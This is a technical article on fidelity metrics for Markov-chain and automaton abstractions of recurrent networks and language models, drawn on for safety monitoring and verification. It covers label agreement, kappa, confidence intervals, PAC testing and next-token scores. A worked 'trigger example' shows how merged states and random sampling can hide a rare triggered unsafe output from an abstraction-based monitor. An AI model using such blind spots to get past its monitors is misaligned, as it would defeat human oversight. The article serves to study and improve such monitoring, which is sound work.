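# Fidelity metrics for Markov abstractions of recurrent and language models

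## What is compared when a Markov abstraction is scored

A Markov abstraction is a small probabilistic model that stands in for a neural network that processes sequences. The network's internal states are long vectors of real numbers that rarely repeat. The abstraction replaces them with a finite set of states and a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. An analyst can draw this table or pass it to a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the chance of ever reaching a given state. Researchers first built these abstractions for recurrent networks, and later for large language models and the agents that run on them. An abstraction's fidelity is how closely it matches the network, and conclusions drawn from the table hold for the network only to that extent. Researchers can score fidelity in several ways because they can compare several aspects of the abstraction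 and the network.

### What the network computes at each step

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the scheme that Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, set out, the hidden state at step t is

hₜ = f(A xₜ + B hₜ₋₁)

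where xₜ is the current input (a word turned into a vector, for instance), A and B are matrices that training has fixed, and f is a nonlinear function such as tanh. A third matrix turns hₜ into a score for each possible output, and a normalising function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. All that the network retains of earlier input sits in hₜ₋₁. Dong and colleagues worked with two common types of RNN, the LSTM and the GRU, which use more elaborate functions than f but follow the same scheme, with 512 numbers in the hidden state. Their networks were classifiers, so only the output after the last word counted: whether a film review was positive, for example.

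At each step, a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Most large language models today are decoder-only transformers, which have no single vector equivalent to hₜ. Instead, their key-value cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token at every layer. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that this cache is an exact internal state for the model. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, describe such transformers as recurrent networks whose hidden state has no size limit, because the cache grows with the text.

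People who build abstractions of language models usually want a more compact representation than the model's full state. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a framework for analysing language models through abstractions, uses the outputs of the model's layers for the current token. For Llama-7b, that means 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers per token. This vector omits the cached entries for earlier tokens, on which later steps also depend, so the abstraction lacks some of the model's memory even before any states are merged.

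An exact finite model exists for any language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window, because there are finitely many possible contexts and the next context depends only on the current one and the token drawn. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) use this to show that the language model is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the token sequences that fit in the window. With two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and they computed the full transition table for a toy model of that size. For GPT-3, they estimated that the table would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries. Dong and colleagues, by comparison, tried abstractions with two to ten clusters of hidden states.

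### From hidden states to a table of probabilities

To build the abstraction, a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, records the hidden state vector at every step, and chooses an abstraction map, which assigns each vector to one abstract state. Song and colleagues compress the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the vectors vary most. They then partition the compressed space with either a grid or a clustering algorithm such as k-means. The grid cuts each direction into equal intervals, so three directions with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells, many of which may stay empty. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre.

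The map turns every run of the network into an abstract trace, the sequence of abstract states the run passed through. One film review in the data of Dong and colleagues has nine words after cleaning. With two clusters, numbered 0 and 1, its trace is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, followed by P for "positive". If the traces contain cᵢ transitions from state i, and cᵢⱼ of them go to state j, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is cᵢⱼ / cᵢ.

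Plain counting gives probability zero to anything missing from the data. *ProbGuard* (2025), which presents a runtime monitor for language-model agents whose abstract states are combinations of true-or-false safety conditions, warns that sparse data can make reachable states look unreachable. Smoothing is a common remedy. For example, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to the logged steps of agents, adds one to every count before dividing.

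Dong and colleagues depart from this procedure by letting one cluster become several states, depending on what came before it. They arrange the abstract traces in a tree with one node for each distinct prefix, then merge two nodes if both end in the same cluster and their estimated futures differ by less than a tolerance.

### The kinds of finite model

Counting transitions between abstract states gives a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), which has a finite set of states, a starting state, and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The definition in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also gives states labels, such as "unsafe", and counts a state as terminal if it leads only to itself. A hidden Markov model has an unobserved Markov chain in which each state emits a visible symbol with fixed probabilities. Song and colleagues fit one using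 the abstract states as the visible symbols.

Automata label their transitions with symbols. In a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), each state assigns a probability to every pair of symbol and next state, and to stopping, and these probabilities sum to one. A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a PFA in which the current state and the symbol together determine the next state, so only the symbol is random. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extract PDFAs from recurrent language models in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*. They observe that such a network differs from a PDFA only in that it may have an unbounded number of reachable states. They add that the analogy does not hold for transformers, although their algorithm still runs on them. A weighted finite automaton (WFA) has one weight matrix per symbol, whose entries need not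 be probabilities, and scores a sequence by multiplying an initial vector, the matrices for the sequence's symbols in order, and a final vector.

An automaton with symbols on its transitions needs a lot of data because it has a separate matrix for each word. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, consider a news dataset with 20,317 distinct words and 205,927 words in all. They estimate that the median word occurs about twice, so roughly half of the matrices are estimated from two observed transitions or fewer. *ReGA* (2025), a safeguard for language models that relies on k-means clusters of their internal representations, uses a DTMC because the vocabulary is too large for a separate table per token. However, a DTMC doesn't take words as input, so it can't label a new sentence unless something else supplies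 the trace.

### Whether the network supplies the trace

Dong and colleagues use the network to determine the path through the automaton. To label a review, they run it through the RNN, convert the hidden states to an abstract trace, and follow that trace through the automaton to the state where it ends. A model checker then computes the probability of reaching each label from that state. For the nine-word review, the result was 0.8463 for "positive" and 0.1537 for "negative". They state that the prediction is based on the RNN's trace and not on the sample itself, because they meant the automaton as an aid to interpretation. Their automaton therefore cannot label a review until the network has processed it, which makes a score computed this way network-fed.

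The automata of Wei and colleagues and of Weiss and colleagues take the words directly as input, the former processing them by matrix multiplication and the latter by table lookup. Once built, they run without the network, so their scores are stand-alone. A DTMC can also run alone, in the more limited sense that one can sample sequences of states from it and compare them with the network's traces.

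The same percentage is stronger evidence in the stand-alone setting than in the network-fed setting. In the network-fed setting, the network resets the abstraction to the correct state at every step, so a wrong prediction at step five doesn't affect the prediction at step six. The trace also includes the cluster of the final hidden state, which is the vector a classifier uses to compute its label. A stand-alone model uses only its own transitions from the first word to the last, so its errors accumulate. Published comparisons that mix the two settings are therefore hard to interpret.

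### Fidelity, accuracy and the inputs behind an average

Dong and colleagues report two percentages for each automaton. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the automaton and the network give the same label, and accuracy is the share on which the automaton gives the correct label. An automaton can have high fidelity and low accuracy if the network itself is often wrong. One of their LSTMs, trained to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, labelled only 74.52% of test strings correctly. Its automaton agreed with it on 99.31% of them and was correct on 74.87%.

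An abstraction with high fidelity must have accuracy close to the network's, because the two accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs on which the models disagree. Similar accuracy, however, does not imply high fidelity. In a two-label task, two models that are each right on 75% of inputs could make their mistakes on entirely different inputs, and would then disagree on half of all inputs. Fidelity is usually more relevant than accuracy for safety work, because the analyst wants the abstraction to reproduce the network's failures.

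Every such percentage is an average over some collection of inputs. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) compare the states of RNNs with the states of the automaton that defines the task. Their formulas compute the share of steps at which the states correspond for each string in a dataset D, then average those shares over D, so each string counts equally whatever its length. Pooling all the steps instead would give longer strings more weight and could produce a different percentage from the same data.

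The choice of sequences on which the abstraction and the model are compared matters more than the choice of formula. They might be the data used to build the abstraction, a held-out test set, text generated by the model itself, or prompts from people trying to break it. A fidelity of 95% on film reviews is no evidence of fidelity on such adversarial prompts. Weiss and colleagues aim for an automaton whose next-token probabilities are close to the network's after every prefix, which is stricter than requiring them to be close on average. In practice they check this by sampling a finite number of sequences from the network and the automaton and looking for a counterexample, so they can miss a prefix that both models rarely produce.

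### The trigger example

The trigger example is an invented network with a rare failure, small enough to score by hand. From a start S, the network goes to a normal state N with probability 0.99 or to a trigger state T with probability 0.01. Both lead to a middle state M. After N, M always leads to a safe end E. After T, M leads to an unsafe end U half the time and to E the other half. T can represent an unusual phrase in the prompt, and M the ordinary text that follows in either case. U is terminal, consistent with the definition in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) that a harmful response stays harmful whatever tokens come next.

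The hidden vectors at M must differ according to what came before, or the network could not behave differently afterwards. The abstraction map nevertheless puts them all in one cell. Ten thousand runs that match the stated probabilities exactly give these counts:

| Transition | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| S to N | 9,900 | 0.99 |
| S to T | 100 | 0.01 |
| N to M | 9,900 | 1 |
| T to M | 100 | 1 |
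| M to E | 9,950 | 0.995 |
| M to U | 50 | 0.005 |

The 9,950 safe exits from M consist of 9,900 runs that came through N and 50 that came through T. The table pools them. Each entry is correct as a frequency, and the fitted chain also gets the overall probability of an unsafe end right, at 0.005. The error appears only in whole traces:

| Trace | Network, runs in 10,000 | Fitted chain, expected runs in 10,000 |
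|---|---|---|
| S, N, M, E | 9,900 | 9,850.5 |
| S, N, M, U | 0 | 49.5 |
| S, T, M, E | 50 | 99.5 |
| S, T, M, U | 50 | 0.5 |

After the trigger, the network fails half the time, while the chain fails one time in 200. In the chain, 99% of unsafe trajectories pass through N, but the network never fails after N.

Mathematicians call this kind of merging lumping. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates a theorem about when lumping preserves the Markov property. If all the states within each merged group have the same probability of moving to any given group, the merged process is still a Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution. In the paper's weather example, "Rain" and "Snow" can merge into "Bad" because each has the same chance of changing to sun. The two kinds of M fail the condition because their probabilities of moving to U are 0 and 0.5. As *Geometric Aspects of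 Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) notes, the merged process is generally not Markov.

A chain that conditioned on the last two states would fix this example, since T comes immediately before M. A longer stretch of M between trigger and ending would require conditioning on correspondingly more states. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) deals with merged processes whose memory is longer than one state but still finite.

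Whether a researcher notices the problem depends on the test and the amount of data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a trial on 15 sets of traces simulated from a chain with two-step memory. A timing test, which compared how long runs take to succeed, did not reject the one-step chain for any of the sets. A memory test, which checked whether the previous state helps predict the next one once the current state is known, rejected it for all 15. The timing test would also miss the problem in the trigger example, because every run ends after exactly three steps in both the network and the chain. The memory test would easily detect the merge with 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that T never occurs, in which case the data contain no evidence of the merge.

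The tree of Dong and colleagues could in principle keep the two kinds of M apart, since it compares futures before merging nodes. But with their chosen constant, and assuming natural logarithms, the tolerance for nodes with 9,900 and 100 visits is about 4.8. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so their test would merge these nodes too. The true difference of 0.5 would exceed the tolerance only at about 1.9 million runs.

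The 0.005 in the fitted chain also depends on the choice of inputs. If a share p of the runs passes through T, the estimated probability of moving from M to U is p/2. For the same network, this estimate is 0.05 when one run in ten contains the trigger and 0.5 when every run does.

A chain like this can be compared with its network in four ways. The first tests whether the two give the same output for an input, here E or U. The second tests whether they agree on the next step from the present state, and the third tests whether they assign the same probabilities to whole traces such as S, T, M, U. The fourth tests whether new inputs take the network through the states and transitions that the chain already contains.

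## Scoring agreement on predicted labels

When the network is a classifier, the obvious test is whether the abstraction gives each input the same label as the network. For a test set T,

fidelity = (number of inputs x in T for which A(x) = R(x)) / |T|

where R(x) is the network's label for x and A(x) is the abstraction's. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSeer*, call this score prediction consistency, and Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, call it the consistency rate.

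### How an abstraction produces a label

The network's label is the one its output layer scores highest after the last word. To find the automaton's label, Dong and colleagues follow the network's abstract trace to its final state s, compute the probability of reaching each label from s, and choose the most probable one.

The probability of reaching a label from s is the average of the probabilities of reaching it from each possible next state, weighted by the chance of moving there. A model checker solves these equations for all states together. Suppose s leads to "positive" with probability 0.3, to "negative" with probability 0.1 and back to itself with probability 0.6. The probability p of ending at "positive" then satisfies p = 0.3 + 0.6p, so p = 0.75. Fidelity does not depend on the size of this probability, so the film review from the previous section, at 0.8463, counts as much as a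 review at 0.51.

The automaton contains label states because Dong and colleagues append a label to each training trace before building it. They describe this as the label of the sample, which suggests that it comes from the dataset and not from the network's output. If so, the automaton learns which clusters go with the correct answer, and it will tend to disagree with the network where the network is wrong. Appending the network's output would suit a fidelity score better.

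Zhang and colleagues predict a label without using the network's trace. Each state of their weighted automaton represents a cluster of the network's hidden states, and they store how often the network predicted each label in that cluster. Reading a word moves weight between the states. In their example, the task is to pick a news topic for the text "recipes for health roasted leeks". After the word "health", there is a weight of 0.54 on a state where the topic "health" has a share of 0.25, and 0.44 on a state where its share is 0.94. The topic's total is then 0.54 × 0.25 + 0.44 × 0.94, or about 0.55.

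### Published results

Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on each of ten datasets, which gave them 20 classifiers. Seven datasets come from the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1. Another contains strings of letters and parentheses, which are valid if the parentheses balance. The last two, RTMR and IMDB, are film reviews. For comparison, they built a deterministic automaton with one state per cluster, which keeps only the most frequent transitions. The average fidelities were:

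| Dataset | Probabilistic automaton | Deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| RTMR | 89% | 64% |
| IMDB | 96% | 62% |

All of these tasks have two labels, so a coin flip would agree with the network half the time. The deterministic automata did little better. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the transitions that these automata drop.

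They also compared their method with the one in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017), which is based on L*, a classical algorithm for learning automata. L* queries the network for the labels of strings it selects, builds an automaton, and revises it whenever it receives a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. With a limit of 400 seconds, it timed out on both sets of film reviews. RTMR alone has 20,995 distinct words, and the automaton needs a transition for every word from every state. On the eight artificial datasets, however, L* averaged about 98.4% fidelity, against 95.0% for the probabilistic automata. Its real advantage is larger than 3.4 points, because its scores are stand-alone and those of the probabilistic automata are network-fed.

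In this second comparison, the probabilistic automata for IMDB scored 95.28% for the LSTM and 85.53% for the GRU, a mean of about 90%, versus 96% in the first comparison. The two experiments used different rules for choosing the number of clusters, and the choice of rule evidently changes the score by several points.

*DeepSeer* is a tool that shows developers an RNN as a state diagram. Wang and colleagues compressed hidden states to 20 dimensions, grouped them into 40 clusters, and measured agreement on held-out data for three tasks. Agreement was 99.88% for toxic comments, 97.04% for insincere questions on the website Quora, and 85.59% for news articles with four possible topics. These scores are network-fed, since the abstraction assigns the network's own hidden states to clusters. The stand-alone automata of Zhang and colleagues agreed with their networks on 86% of toxic comments, from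 a different dataset, and on 77% of texts in the QC dataset. When a word had not occurred in a given state, Zhang and colleagues gave it the transitions of the most similar known word. When they spread the weight evenly over all states instead, agreement fell to 77% and 50%.

Later work has mostly returned to small formal languages. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) reports 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita grammars, with automata of one to four states, and again reports 100% after replacing the symbols 0 and 1 with ranges of real numbers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the L* method to small one-layer transformers. Agreement was between 95% and 100% on five of the seven languages tested, 65% on another, and 49.6% on Parity, the language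 of strings with an odd number of ones.

High scores on the Tomita grammars do not carry over to harder languages. *DeepDFA* (2024) includes tests with noisy data from random 20-state automata. In one of these settings, the LSTMs were right on 99.7% of strings on average and the automata that L* extracted from them on 74.4%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a quarter of the strings.

### When one label dominates

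In the trigger example, the network's label is the ending, E or U. To score the chain, an analyst follows each run as far as M and takes the chain's more probable ending from there as its prediction. (Including the last state of the trace would reveal the ending and guarantee 100% agreement.) The chain reaches E from M with probability 0.995, so it predicts E for every run. The network ends at U in 50 of 10,000 runs, so agreement is 99.5% even though the chain misses every failure.

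Several scores expose this. Recall on U is the share of the network's U outputs that the abstraction also labels U, here 0 out of 50. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recalls on all the labels, so each label counts equally however rare it is. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two models gave their labels independently, each at its own overall rates. For the chain, pₑ = 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 0.995. This equals pₒ, so kappa is zero.

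The same calculation gives a less obvious result when the analyst changes the abstraction. Suppose one version draws its label at random from the chain's probabilities, so that it predicts U once in 200 runs. Suppose another splits M into two states according to whether the run came through T, which reproduces the network exactly, and predicts U after every trigger. (After T the two endings are equally likely, so the choice of U breaks a tie.)

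| Rule for the label | Agreement | Recall on U | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted chain, most probable ending | 99.5% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Fitted chain, ending drawn at random | 99.0% | 0.5% | 50% | 0 |
| M split in two, U after the trigger | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0.66 |

A perfect model of the network's dynamics gets the same label agreement as a chain that never predicts a failure. The perfect model catches all 50 failures but raises 50 false alarms, so it makes as many errors as the chain, which misses every failure. An analyst who selected abstractions by label agreement would have no reason to prefer the perfect model.

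Kappa also has a weakness in that it depends on how common each label is in the test set. If the trigger appeared in half of the runs, the split model would still have a recall of 100% on U, but its kappa would fall to 0.5. Kappa is therefore best reported alongside the recalls and the full table of label counts. Slimi and colleagues similarly separate strings that the network rejects but the automaton accepts from the reverse error. Their method deliberately overgeneralises from the traces, which tends to cause the first kind of error, while having too few traces tends to cause the second.

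The easiest safeguard is a constant-label baseline, the fidelity of a rule that always gives the network's most common label. Few published results include one, but some can be estimated. In the toxic-comment data behind *DeepSeer*, 92,062 of 100,000 training comments have the majority label, and the network is right on 95% of them. It must therefore output the majority label between 87% and 97% of the time, so the baseline is in that range. The abstraction's fidelity of 99.88% is well above it. On news topics, the fidelity is 85.59%. If the four topics are about equally common, chance agreement there is only 25% and kappa is about 0.81. A fidelity of 85.59% on the toxic comments would be below the baseline.

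Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so a rule that always predicts the same label would score near 50%. Their 86% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.72.

### Networks that are often wrong

The Tomita results of Dong and colleagues compare less well with such a baseline. Tomita 5, the task from the previous section, accepts strings with even numbers of both 0s and 1s. The test strings have lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28, and half of these lengths are odd. No odd-length string is valid, and about half of the even-length strings are. If the sampling is uniform, always answering "invalid" is therefore right about 75% of the time. The two networks were right on 74.52% and 75.39% of the strings. They may have learned little more than to reject, in which case the 99.31% fidelity of the LSTM's automaton was easy to achieve.

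Tomita 6 contains the strings in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three, about a third of all strings. A rule that rejects every string would be right on about two-thirds of them, and the networks were right on 63.99% and 66.42%. Their automata had fidelities of 86.48% and 88.07%. If the networks rejected more than about nine strings in ten, the constant rule would have matched them better than the automata did. Counts of the networks' predicted labels would show whether they did, and any fidelity score should be reported with these counts.

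An automaton can also lose fidelity by being more accurate than the network. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on a language they call G₃, which describes moves along a row of three squares. In all three runs, their method recovered exactly the machine that generated the training data. That machine agreed with the transformer on only 95.0% of predictions, because the transformer made mistakes on long sequences and the machine made none. An analyst who checked the machine for faults would find none, even though the transformer gets 5% of predictions wrong. For safety work, fidelity is worth computing separately on the inputs the network gets wrong, because they have little effect on the average when the network is usually right.

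### The choice of test strings

Adriaensen and Maene trained on sequences of length 32 and scored only the last ten positions of sequences of length 100. On Parity, the extracted machine and the transformer agreed for about the first 18 positions on average, but by the end of the sequence their agreement was no better than chance. Agreement would have been far higher on strings of length ten. Weiss and colleagues address this by reporting agreement at several lengths. For GRUs trained on random ten-state languages, agreement between the extracted automata and the networks was at least 99.8% at lengths 10, 50, 100 and 1,000.

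Analysts can also choose the mix of labels in the test set. Random strings rarely belong to a restrictive language. Tomita 1, for example, contains only strings of 1s, so there is one valid string of each length. The test set of Dong and colleagues has 156 strings of at most ten different lengths. If no string occurs twice, always predicting "invalid" is right for at least 146 of them, or 93.6%. Adriaensen and Maene counteract this by generating strings from the target machine and steering each step towards the states visited least so far. This gives a fairer test of the rare labels, but the resulting percentage no longer estimates agreement on natural inputs, which requires a separate test set.

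An extracted automaton may assign no label to some inputs. Weiss and colleagues tried an older extraction method that cuts every dimension of the hidden state in half. The automata often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of length 1,000, because they lacked the necessary transitions. On the strings they could process, their accuracy was often above 99%, so scoring only those strings would make an almost useless automaton look excellent. The natural convention is to count unprocessed strings as disagreements.

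Two models can agree almost perfectly on a sensible test set and still accept different languages. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) reports almost 100% accuracy on Tomita 7 in all five runs, but the extracted automaton was exactly right in only three.

### Tuning and repeated extraction

Dong and colleagues let the user set a target fidelity. Their algorithm starts with two clusters, builds an automaton, and measures its fidelity on the training set, then repeats with one more cluster until the score reaches the target or time runs out. The training score is biased upwards because the algorithm stops as soon as the score reaches the target, whether through luck or real improvement. They avoid most of this bias by reporting fidelity on a separate test set. In the comparison with L*, the target was 99%, and only three of the 20 automata reached it on the test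 data.

Choosing the number of clusters on the test set would be a more serious mistake. Suppose an analyst builds nine abstractions, with two to ten clusters, and each has a true fidelity of 95%. If their errors were independent, the best of the nine would score about 97.4% on average on 160 test strings. Abstractions of the same network make overlapping errors, so the bias would usually be smaller, but the analyst can easily avoid it by keeping a third set of inputs for the final score.

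Adding clusters does not reliably increase fidelity. For IMDB, Dong and colleagues found that fidelity sometimes fell as they added clusters, while the GRU's automaton grew from 5 states to 1,505. They also found no clear relation between an automaton's fidelity and its success at detecting adversarial texts, so fidelity does not predict how well an automaton will work for every use.

Clustering also starts from random centres, so repeating the extraction can give a different automaton. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) describes 130 extractions for each Tomita grammar, with varying numbers of clusters and starting points. All the extractions for grammar 1 produced a fully accurate automaton, compared with 50% for grammar 3 and 75% on average. The score from a single extraction may therefore not be typical, and a paper that reports only its best score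 overstates what the method usually achieves.

### Sampling error

The automata that Dong and colleagues extracted for Tomita 1 agreed with their networks on all 156 test strings. If the true rate of disagreement is d, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n independent inputs is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for d gives the upper limit on d at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/n (the rule of three). The limit is 1.9% for the 156 Tomita 1 strings and 0.4% for the 727 Tomita 4 strings, on which the L* automata also scored 100%.

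Scores below 100% need an interval with two ends. Wilson's method is a common choice because it behaves well near 100%, where the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" can run past the maximum. Two of the results above show how much the sample size matters:

| Network | Test inputs | Fidelity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2, LSTM | 160 | 95.6% | 91.2% to 97.9% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 933 | 95.3% | 93.7% to 96.5% |

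The per-label scores have much wider intervals because each uses only the inputs with that label. A test set of 933 runs from the trigger example would contain about five unsafe endings. An abstraction that predicted all five correctly could still have a true recall as low as 55%.

### Guarantees from random equivalence tests

L* must check whether its proposed automaton is equivalent to the network. Weiss and colleagues think an exact check is likely intractable, so in practice the algorithm uses an approximation. The simplest is to draw random strings and look for one on which the automaton and the network disagree.

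Such a test supports a guarantee known as probably approximately correct, or PAC. The analyst chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement ε, a tolerated chance of being misled δ, and a distribution D from which to draw strings. If the automaton disagrees with the network on more than ε of the strings from D, then m independent draws all agree with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). It is therefore enough to draw

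m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

strings. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300. This is the rule of three again, used to choose the sample size in advance.

L* proposes many automata in turn, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass. The standard correction allows the i-th test a failure probability of only δ/2ⁱ, so the total failure probability is at most δ however many tests the algorithm needs. The i-th test then requires (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε strings. With the same settings, this is 369 strings for the first automaton and 993 for the tenth. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) takes a related approach, sampling from both models and proving that the test converges in probability under a relaxed notion of equivalence.

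The guarantee covers only strings from D, and an experiment with balanced parentheses shows how little that can be worth. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings over 28 symbols, the letters a to z and the two parentheses, with nesting up to 11 levels deep. They ran L* once with random strings as the equivalence test and once with their own method, and measured agreement on the networks' training data:

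| Network | Random strings | Deepest nesting | Guided search | Deepest nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 87.12% | 2 | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | 94.19% | 3 | 99.98% | 8 |

The shortest string with three levels of nesting is "((()))", which a uniform random draw of six symbols produces about once in 482 million tries. An automaton that rejects anything nested deeper than two levels can therefore agree with the network on nearly all random strings, and pass a PAC test with a small ε, while disagreeing on 13% of the training data.

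Weiss and colleagues' guided search compares the proposed automaton with a second one, built from a partition of the network's hidden states. When the two differ on a string, the search corrects whichever one disagrees with the network's label, so every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network. For an LSTM that recognised simple email addresses and had made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings, this search found misclassified strings such as "25.net" within seconds. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. However, the search offers no PAC guarantee, and Weiss and colleagues warn that the network may still differ from both automata when they agree.

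## Scoring agreement on the next state or next token

A language model gives a probability distribution after every token, so an analyst can compare the abstraction with the network at each step of a run. One-step scores also suit models that generate text, which, unlike classifiers, have no final label to compare.

### The one-step scores

Let p be the network's distribution over the next token after a prefix, and let q be the abstraction's. The top-choice hit rate is the share of prefixes after which p and q have the same most probable token. Word error rate (WER), as Weiss and colleagues define it for automata, is one minus the hit rate. In speech recognition, the term refers to a count of inserted, deleted and substituted words. To handle ties, Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, divides the number of tokens that are top in both distributions by the number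 that are top in either. If two tokens tie for first place in p and q's only top token is one of them, the score is one half.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares the k most probable tokens instead of only the first:

NDCGₖ = Σₙ [p(aₙ) / log₂(n + 1)] / Σₙ [p(bₙ) / log₂(n + 1)], with n running from 1 to k

where a₁, a₂, … are the abstraction's most probable tokens in order, and b₁, b₂, … are the network's. The logarithm gives lower ranks less weight. Both sums use the network's probabilities, so the abstraction's own probabilities matter only through the order they produce.

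Total variation distance uses the probabilities themselves:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. An analyst can report its average or its maximum over all prefixes.

A case with three tokens shows how far these scores can diverge:

| Model | Token a | Token b | Token c | Top choice agrees | NDCG₂ | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
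| Network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | | |
| Abstraction 1 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | yes | 1 | 0.38 |
| Abstraction 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 | no | 0.86 | 0.16 |

Abstraction 1 has a perfect hit rate and NDCG because it ranks the tokens in the right order. But it understates the probability of c by a factor of 20, which matters if c is the first token of a harmful reply. Although abstraction 2 gets the top token wrong, its probabilities are much closer to the network's for all three tokens.

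Total variation can also hide disagreement about a rare token. The distance can be only 0.01 even when the network gives a token probability 0.01 and the abstraction gives it zero.

Some papers use "total variation distance" for a different quantity. The formula in Weiss and colleagues takes the largest gap in probability on any single token, whereas total variation takes the largest gap on any set of tokens. If the network spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens and the abstraction spreads its own evenly over ten others, the total variation distance is 1, but the largest single-token gap is 0.1. Nguyen warns that the single-token gap can understate the difference in this way when both distributions are spread thinly over many tokens.

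For abstractions built from hidden states, the analyst may want to score the next abstract state instead of the next token. With a language model, the analyst can in principle compute the exact distribution over next abstract states by appending each possible token, running the model, mapping the new hidden state to its abstract state, and adding up the probabilities of the tokens that lead to each one. This takes one run per token in the vocabulary, so counting sampled transitions usually takes less compute.

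Michalenko and colleagues define a network-fed version, called transitional accuracy, for networks that recognise formal languages. They decode the network's hidden state into an automaton state, apply the automaton's transition for the next symbol, and check whether the result matches the state decoded from the next hidden state.

Michalenko and colleagues also observe that merging states makes decoding them trivially easier. Merging inflates next-state agreement in the same way, and an abstraction with a single state always predicts the next state correctly. Next-state scores are therefore comparable only between abstractions with the same states, or at least a similar number of them. Next-token scores avoid this problem because merging states does not change the set of tokens to predict.

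### Extracting a PDFA with a local tolerance

Weiss and colleagues use one-step agreement both to build their automata and to score them. Their algorithm adapts L* to networks that output probabilities. It keeps a table with a row for each prefix it has tried and a column for each suffix. Each cell holds the network's probability for the last token of the suffix, given everything before it. Because this probability is conditional, it does not shrink towards zero as the prefix gets longer.

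Two rows match if their entries in each column differ by at most a tolerance t. The algorithm adds rows until every one-token extension of a row matches some row in the table. If two rows match but their extensions do not, it adds a column that distinguishes the two rows. It then groups matching rows into states and gives each state the average of its rows' next-token probabilities, weighted by prefix probability.

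Two values can each match a third without matching each other. With t = 0.1, the values 0.10 and 0.26 both match 0.18, but they differ by 0.16. The algorithm therefore splits groups until all the rows in each group match one another and each token leads from a group to only one other group.

The algorithm searches for counterexamples in up to 500 sequences from the network and up to 500 from the automaton. If any next-token probability differs between the two by more than t, the algorithm adds the offending prefixes to the table and continues. Weiss and colleagues prove that the automaton is within t of the network after every prefix in the table, even if the user stops the algorithm early. The algorithm checks other prefixes only by sampling. If a trigger occurs once in 10,000 runs, 500 samples from the network have a 95% chance of missing it.

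On the trigger example, this method has an advantage over counting transitions because the rarity of T does not dilute the difference it measures. It queries the network about M after N and M after T separately, and finds that the probability of U differs by 0.5. However, in most of their experiments Weiss and colleagues stop the algorithm from exploring tokens with probability below 0.01, because trained networks rarely give impossible tokens a probability of exactly zero, and following such tokens can create many useless states. This threshold would also exclude a genuine trigger with probability 0.009.

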